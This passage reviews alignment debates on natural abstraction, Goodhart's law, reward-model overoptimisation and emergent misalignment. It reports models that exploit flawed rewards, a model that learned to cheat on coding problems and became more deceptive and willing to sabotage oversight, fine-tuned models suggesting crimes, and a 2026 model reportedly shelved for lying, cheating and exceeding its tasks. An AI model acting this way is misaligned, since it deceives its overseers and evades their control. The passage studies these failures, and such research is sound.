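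### The bridge

Wentworth compared Maxwell's proposals to a wooden truss bridge. A picture of a truss doesn't answer someone who says that long bridges are hard to build, because the truss will certainly fail beyond some unknown length. Maxwell complained that when he wanted to discuss whether the bridge could be extended, Wentworth changed the subject to whether it could carry heavy trucks.

Maxwell also had a broader complaint about the burden of proof, saying that Wentworth's claim that it is very hard to build a reliably safe AI could be true even of a design with a 99.9% chance of being safe. He knew of no good written defence of the claim that every straightforward method must fail at some point. He thought people rejected simple proposals because they all assumed such proposals fail, so nothing ever counted as evidence against that belief.

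Wentworth answered that the argument had no standard reference because it can be made in one sentence, by asking what Bayesian updates on low-level physics would do. He conceded that he had not properly separated whether a method would work on a weak system from whether it would keep working as systems improved. dxu thought Maxwell had repeatedly misrepresented Wentworth and dragged in the views of people who weren't there, although Wentworth said Maxwell had correctly pointed out seeming inconsistencies.

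Maxwell was right that one sentence is not enough to support such a strong conclusion. Wentworth's argument implies that systems selected purely for prediction fail beyond some point, but it gives no useful estimate of where that point is, and it might lie beyond anything people ever build. Still, Maxwell had no estimate either, and not knowing where the point lies is a good reason not to rely on such systems when the stakes are high.

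### How their views developed

Maxwell later distinguished two versions of the natural abstraction idea. The "useful abstraction hypothesis" is that simple summaries of complicated systems often predict them well. The "unique abstraction hypothesis" is that there is only one natural summary, so people and AI would share it. He believed only the first. He pointed out that some ancient cultures had no concept of zero, and that a superintelligent AI might have equally basic concepts that people have not yet invented.

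Maxwell was still optimistic, partly because of what captions could teach a system and partly because he thought a system could hold enough useful abstractions to include the human ones. Someone would then have to check which abstractions matched the human ones, a problem he considered important and tractable. This is a version of the pointing problem, so by then he and Wentworth disagreed mainly about how hard it was.

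Wentworth said he was fairly confident only that the things people care about, such as trees and other people, are natural abstractions. He was much less sure about human values, which vary more between cultures. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (June 2024), he guessed that most of his disagreement with Yudkowsky came from natural abstraction. He took Yudkowsky to expect AIs to think in concepts fundamentally alien to people, at least where it matters. He wrote that if this were true, a 99% chance of doom would be entirely reasonable, but he gave that view only about a 10–20% chance of being right.

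Yudkowsky replied that he wouldn't be surprised to find distinct thoughts about electrons inside an AI, but he expected much larger differences in concepts that depend on the thinker's own workings. "Easy to understand", for instance, may correspond to nothing in a machine that has no such thing as effort. He thinks human values and corrigibility (an AI's willingness to let people correct it) both depend heavily on the thinker in this way. Another commenter answered that representing what people value would still be efficient for an AI that has to predict them, which is similar to an argument Maxwell had made about captions.

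Yudkowsky suspected that more of the disagreement was about whether machine learning can robustly point an AI in any direction its builders intend, even if the AI has a suitable concept. Wentworth doubted that they disagreed about this, because he did not expect machine learning to do that either. He placed most of his hope in other techniques, such as finding the search process inside a network and giving it a new target. Wentworth therefore agreed with Yudkowsky, not Maxwell, about whether examples are enough to make a system pursue the right concept.

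### Search inside a text predictor

Maxwell himself took some of these dangers seriously. In September 2020 he published a post arguing that training could lead GPT to develop an internal search process, and so become a mesa-optimiser. He began by noting that choosing one word at a time can lead to a dead end, such as a line of verse that ends in "orange", which is very hard to rhyme. Beam search avoids this by following several continuations at once, keeping only the most probable few at each step, and choosing the passage that is most probable as a whole.

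A model that looked ahead in a similar way internally might predict poems better. It would find many ways to continue after "marigold" and few after "orange", so it would give "marigold" a higher probability. Whenever the real poem used "marigold", training would push the model towards computations that favour such words, including looking ahead. A commenter objected that a perfect next-word predictor would gain nothing from looking ahead, because its probabilities would already take the future into account. Maxwell replied that he was talking about what might develop during training, while the model was still imperfect.

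Maxwell worried that a model might learn to plan for one task and reuse the ability elsewhere. If its training data included chess problems in which Black must win in six moves, it could predict the solutions better by planning the moves. A general ability to plan might then appear in unexpected contexts, and in the worst case the model might look for ways to attack the software that runs it. He suggested comparing the model with an ordinary beam search during training and skipping any update that moved its predictions towards those of the beam search. This would slow training, and he acknowledged that other kinds of internal optimisation might still develop.

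In the comments under that post, Maxwell guessed that a competent optimiser for human values would be closer to a competent optimiser for something slightly different than to an incompetent optimiser for human values. Training aimed at human values could therefore easily produce, partway through, a system that very competently pursued slightly wrong values. He thought running such a system would probably be dangerous, even during training. This is very close to the fragility-of-value argument, which he evidently still took seriously for powerful optimisers with almost-right values.

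## Tests of what happens when a learned concept is optimised or trained in

How much harm an almost-right goal does depends on the kind of error in it. Scott Garrabrant, another alignment researcher, had asked how to formalise Goodhart's law. In *Constructing Goodhart*, Wentworth looked for a model in which optimising a slightly wrong goal is worse than not optimising at all. He found this surprisingly hard, and quoted Maxwell to explain why. Maxwell had written that if a proxy is the thing you want plus unrelated noise of roughly constant size, "you're still best off maximizing the heck out of that proxy". The option with the highest score will tend to have a lot of noise and also a lot of what you want.

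### A goal plus noise

Call the goal U, the noise N and the proxy P, so that P = U + N. Suppose that U and N are independent and that each follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of zero. Among options with a proxy score of p, the average value of the goal is

E[U | P = p] = p · var(U) / (var(U) + var(N))

where var is the variance, a measure of spread. If the two variances are equal, an option that scores 4 has an expected U of 2. The score is twice as good as the reality, but an option that scores 6 is still better, with an expected U of 3.

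If both variances are 1 and someone picks the highest-scoring of 1,000 options, the chosen option has an average U of about 2.3. Choosing by U directly would give 3.2. With a million options, choosing by the proxy gives about 3.4. The error lowers the average U, but under these assumptions more optimisation always raises it.

The result changes if very large errors are common enough. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies heavy-tailed noise, in which huge values are rare but much less rare than in a normal distribution. It proves that if the noise is independent of the goal and has a sufficiently heavier tail, demanding ever higher scores eventually brings the average value of the goal back to where it started. For example, if the noise exceeds a large number x with probability 1/x³, it exceeds 20 about once in 8,000 options. A normally distributed goal with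 a variance of 1 exceeds even 10 about once in 10^23. Nearly every option that scores 20 therefore has an ordinary goal value and a very large error.

Developers often penalise a model in training for moving too far from its original behaviour, as measured by KL divergence. Kwa and colleagues proved that this doesn't help if the error in the reward is heavy-tailed. The model can then get an arbitrarily high average reward by very occasionally producing an answer whose reward is far too high, while staying almost identical to the original and becoming no more useful. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, also proved that the tail of the error determines whether too much optimisation is useless or harmful.

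Noise can also cause trouble if it depends on the goal. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, U is normal with a variance of 1. The noise has a variance of 4 when U is between −1 and 1, and is zero otherwise. Among options that score at least 1, the average U works out at about 0.74. Among those that score at least 3 it is only 0.34, because most of them are mediocre options with lucky noise. However high the bar goes, the average never passes 1. (Kwa and colleagues give the limit as 0, but the mediocre options closest to 1 need the least luck, so the limit is 1.)

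Maxwell's wording excludes this case, since he specified noise that is unrelated to the goal and roughly constant in size. He also saw that real systems might not meet this condition. He wrote that a machine learning model probably makes larger errors on inputs unlike its training data, so its highest-scoring inputs might be strange ones that it has scored too highly.

### Trade-offs

Wentworth's own model doesn't rely on noise. He uses the story of Soviet nail factories whose managers had to maximise the number of nails, and so made tiny, useless ones. The value of the output depends on the number, size and strength of the nails. Adding machines affects only the number, so the number is a good guide to how many machines to install. But a smaller mould gives more nails of worse quality, unless the mould was much too big to begin with, in which case shrinking it improves both number and quality.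 Wentworth expects that people have usually already made the improvements that make nothing else worse, so pushing one measure further must make another worse.

A commenter illustrated this with two variables. Suppose you want to maximise x + y, but x² + y² cannot exceed 2. The best choice is x = y = 1, for a total of 2. If you can measure only x and maximise that, you get x = 1.41 and y = 0, and the total falls to 1.41.

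How fragile value is in such a model depends on how its parts combine. Suppose there are 100 goods instead of two, the sum of their squares is limited to 100, and the objective omits one of them. If value is the sum of the goods, it falls from 100 to about 99.5, but if value is their product, it falls to zero. Yudkowsky's example of a future without boredom assumes something like the product. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith says the nearest thing he has seen to a formal argument for fragility is extremal Goodhart, the idea that a proxy which tracks the goal among ordinary options stops doing so among extreme ones. He doesn't consider the argument airtight, because someone still has to explain when and why the proxy stops tracking the goal.

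### The Goodhart Game

Maxwell wanted to measure how well AI systems cope with this. In *The Goodhart Game*, published on 18 November 2019, he began with adversarial examples, inputs an attacker designs to make a model go wrong. He thought alignment researchers overrated them as a model of Goodhart's law, because no attacker is involved when an AI picks an input that scores well, and because any model that ever makes mistakes is open to attack.

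He illustrated the second point with a model that is 99% accurate and an attacker whose own model is 99.9% accurate. The attacker looks for inputs on which the two disagree, and Maxwell said the attacker's model would be right about 10 times out of 11. This is correct if the errors are independent and there are only two possible labels. In 100,000 inputs, only the attacker's model is right on 999 and only the other model is right on 99, so the attacker's model is right in 999 of 1,098 disagreements, or 91%.

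In the contest he proposed instead, a program receives labelled data from an unknown function, which stands in for what its operator wants, and proposes the input that it thinks will give the highest output. Its score is based on regret, the function's true maximum minus its value at the proposed input. Maxwell then added several complications:

- Most outputs are negative, as most things a powerful AI could do at random would be bad. The program may abstain, which counts as an output of 0.
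- Some of the labels are wrong, perhaps completely random.
- The program has to choose from a region with few or no labelled examples, because a real system will face new circumstances.
- It may get a limited number of queries to the true function, like an AI that asks its operator questions.

The function could be a secret piece of code or a human judgement, such as how much a picture looks like a cat. A program that had seen only tawny cats might have to produce a black one. Maxwell wanted enough problems to tell whether a program could get its rate of negative outputs well below 0.1%.

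Gurkenglas, a commenter, objected that the 10-in-11 argument proves too much. In Gurkenglas's example, a perfect cat detector beats one that also labels close-ups of the sun as cats, but those close-ups are far from any image an attacker would be likely to start from, so they aren't adversarial examples. Maxwell answered that he counted any input someone can deliberately use to fool the model as an adversarial example. His broader definition is more useful for Goodhart's law, because a system that searches for the most cat-like image isn't restricted to images near ordinary photographs.

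Charlie Steiner, another commenter, pointed out that training a system to play the game well would take a great deal of computation. Each training example requires training a whole model, which needs examples of its own, so the work would always lag behind the best systems. He still expected researchers to learn useful general lessons from it. Maxwell said researchers could also use the game to compare existing methods, such as quantilisation, in which a system picks at random from its top few per cent of options instead of taking the best one.

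### Faces

In 2022 Katja Grace and Nate Soares argued about the same problem using pictures of faces. Grace pointed out that image generators learn to draw realistic faces without leaving out anything important, such as the nose, although nobody could write down exactly what a face looks like. She suggested that machines might learn human values equally well. Soares replied that asking such a system for the most face-like thing possible produces something that isn't a face at all.

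Critics said that Soares had misunderstood how the generators work. One critic found that the most probable output of a well-known generator was a normal face. Soares's defenders answered that the most probable output is the wrong thing to look at. Someone who wants a superb essay wants the one that scores highest for quality, not the most probable one, which would be a single word, or one word repeated if you correct for length. The scoring therefore has to stay accurate under a search that would find any bad essay it overrates.

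Grace's defenders were thinking of a model that produces typical examples of what it has learned, and Soares's of a model that scores options while something else searches for the highest score. Many face generators contain both kinds of model. In a generative adversarial network, one network (the generator) produces faces, a second (the discriminator) estimates whether they are real, and the two train together. One participant predicted that if you stopped training the discriminator and kept training the generator, the pictures would become weird, because the generator would learn to exploit the discriminator's errors.

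Maxwell proposes both a system that writes code from a README, which can produce a typical program for that description, and a system that uses predicted approval as its reward, which maximises a score. One commenter suggested combining the two approaches by having a planner generate realistic futures and steering it towards the ones that score well. Another objected that this works for faces because they are common in the training data, whereas a very good future might look nothing like anything people have seen.

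Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, make a similar distinction. They consider an agent that maximises a fixed objective based only on outcomes, in a world where optimising an unrelated objective would be far worse than doing nothing useful. They prove that under certain conditions a sufficiently capable agent will cause a catastrophe unless its designer supplies an impractically large amount of information about what people want. The result does not cover systems trained to imitate human actions, and limiting the agent's abilities by the right amount makes it both safe and valuable. The result is a serious problem for the idea that a few labels are enough to define a goal for a powerful optimiser, but the information need not all come from labels. Maxwell would presumably say that most of it is already in the text the model learned from.

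### Optimising a learned reward

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton ran an experiment quite close to Maxwell's game. Human judgements are expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people and treated its scores as the truth. As proxies, they trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to predict which answer in a pair the larger model would choose. They then optimised a language model against these proxies, either by reinforcement learning or by best-of-n, generating n answers and keeping the one with the highest proxy score.

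The true score rose at first and then fell. For best-of-n it followed the formula d(α − βd), where d is the square root of the KL divergence and α and β depend on the proxy. The true score therefore peaks at d = α/(2β) and falls back to its starting value at d = α/β. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using values of n up to 1,000, then confirmed it for values up to 60,000. Larger proxies and more data both gave better results.

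Independent normal noise can't explain the fall, because the true score would then keep rising with the proxy. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mostly to extremal Goodhart. For example, if longer answers are usually better in the training data, a proxy may keep rewarding length after extra length stops helping. Kwa and colleagues reached a compatible explanation. They suspect that the errors depend on the true value, because the scores of the two reward models they tested looked light-tailed.

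In the same experiment, proxies of every size did barely better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, even though they started from language models already trained on a lot of text. That is many more than "a few", but the models were small by later standards and were learning a broad judgement of quality, which is harder to define than the concept of a koala.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with a 70-billion-parameter model supplying the true scores, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The best true score achievable by optimising the proxy grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If the gain were exactly proportional to that quantity, it would be only 40% larger with 300,000 comparisons than with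 600, and doubling the gain achieved with 600 would take about 130 billion comparisons.

This partly supports Maxwell, since the early examples provide most of the benefit. But the theory also implies that the number of candidates worth searching grows only about as fast as the number of comparisons. A system that searches far more candidates than that gains nothing from the extra search and may do worse. Maxwell would reject the theory's assumption that a comparison reveals nothing about answers outside the pair, because transfer learning works by carrying examples over to new cases. Even so, the predicted curve explained 95–99% of the variation in most of the tests of real reward models on new prompts.

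### Narrow training with broad effects

Gao and Aouad measured the effect of optimising a learned score. Other experiments have tested which concept a model picks up from its examples. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect known as emergent misalignment. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. It did not appear when the code was secure, or when the requests presented the insecure code as educational.

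*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., OpenAI, 2025) found the same effect in models trained on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and several other subjects. When asked for quick ways to make money, the model trained on bad car advice first suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice. Reinforcement learning could also produce the effect, even though it gives a model only a number for each answer. The researchers took this as a sign that general misalignment is "easy to specify", perhaps because the model already represents it.

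They looked for that representation with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a model's internal activity into features that people can often interpret. From 2.1 million features, they picked out the ten that most strongly controlled the misalignment. The strongest, which they named the "toxic persona" feature, is most active on quotations from morally dubious characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four publicly downloadable models. Strengthening a single feature produced misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. They searched a million web documents for the origin of these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

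This is some of the best evidence for Maxwell's account of how training works. The models had learned the concept of a villain from human writing, and a small amount of further training on nothing but insecure code was enough to bring it out. The examples fitted "write insecure code" and "be the kind of character who would do this" equally well, just as the labels in Maxwell's own example fit both altruism and having many grandchildren. The educational version suggests a remedy he would like, because changing the context of the examples changed what the model learned from them. But the person choosing the examples has to know which other concepts they fit, and people evidently did not expect the insecure code to fit the concept of a villain.

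Good behaviour was just as easy to restore. Wang and colleagues took GPT-4o after its training on insecure code and trained it on secure code for 35 steps of four examples each, or about 140 examples (they give 120 and 200 in different places). This left only 0.1% of its answers misaligned, and the same number of steps on correct health advice left 0.5%. On a wider set of questions, however, some kinds of bad behaviour had not quite returned to normal after 180 steps. The model trained on health advice was also more likely than the one trained on secure code to keep writing insecure code, so the few examples had changed its general behaviour more thoroughly than the habit that caused the problem.

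The tests could also miss a problem that was visible inside the model. When only 5% of the training examples were bad, the models scored 0% for misalignment, but the toxic persona feature was already more active. It was also more active in a model that had learned to cheat on coding problems. That model scored 0% on the main test, yet it had become more deceptive and more willing to sabotage oversight. Someone who used Maxwell's method and checked only the model's answers might easily have thought the method had worked.

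### GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release its new model GPT-6.1 Astra (Ray, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*, 2026). The company had planned to launch it in October. According to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026), the model had tried to deceive researchers in internal tests and had gone beyond the tasks they gave it.

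We can't tell from one cancelled model whether the examples were at fault, since training may also have rewarded deception directly. But OpenAI presumably had far more feedback to train on than Maxwell had in mind in 2020, and a model this advanced could surely have explained why it is wrong to deceive the people testing it.
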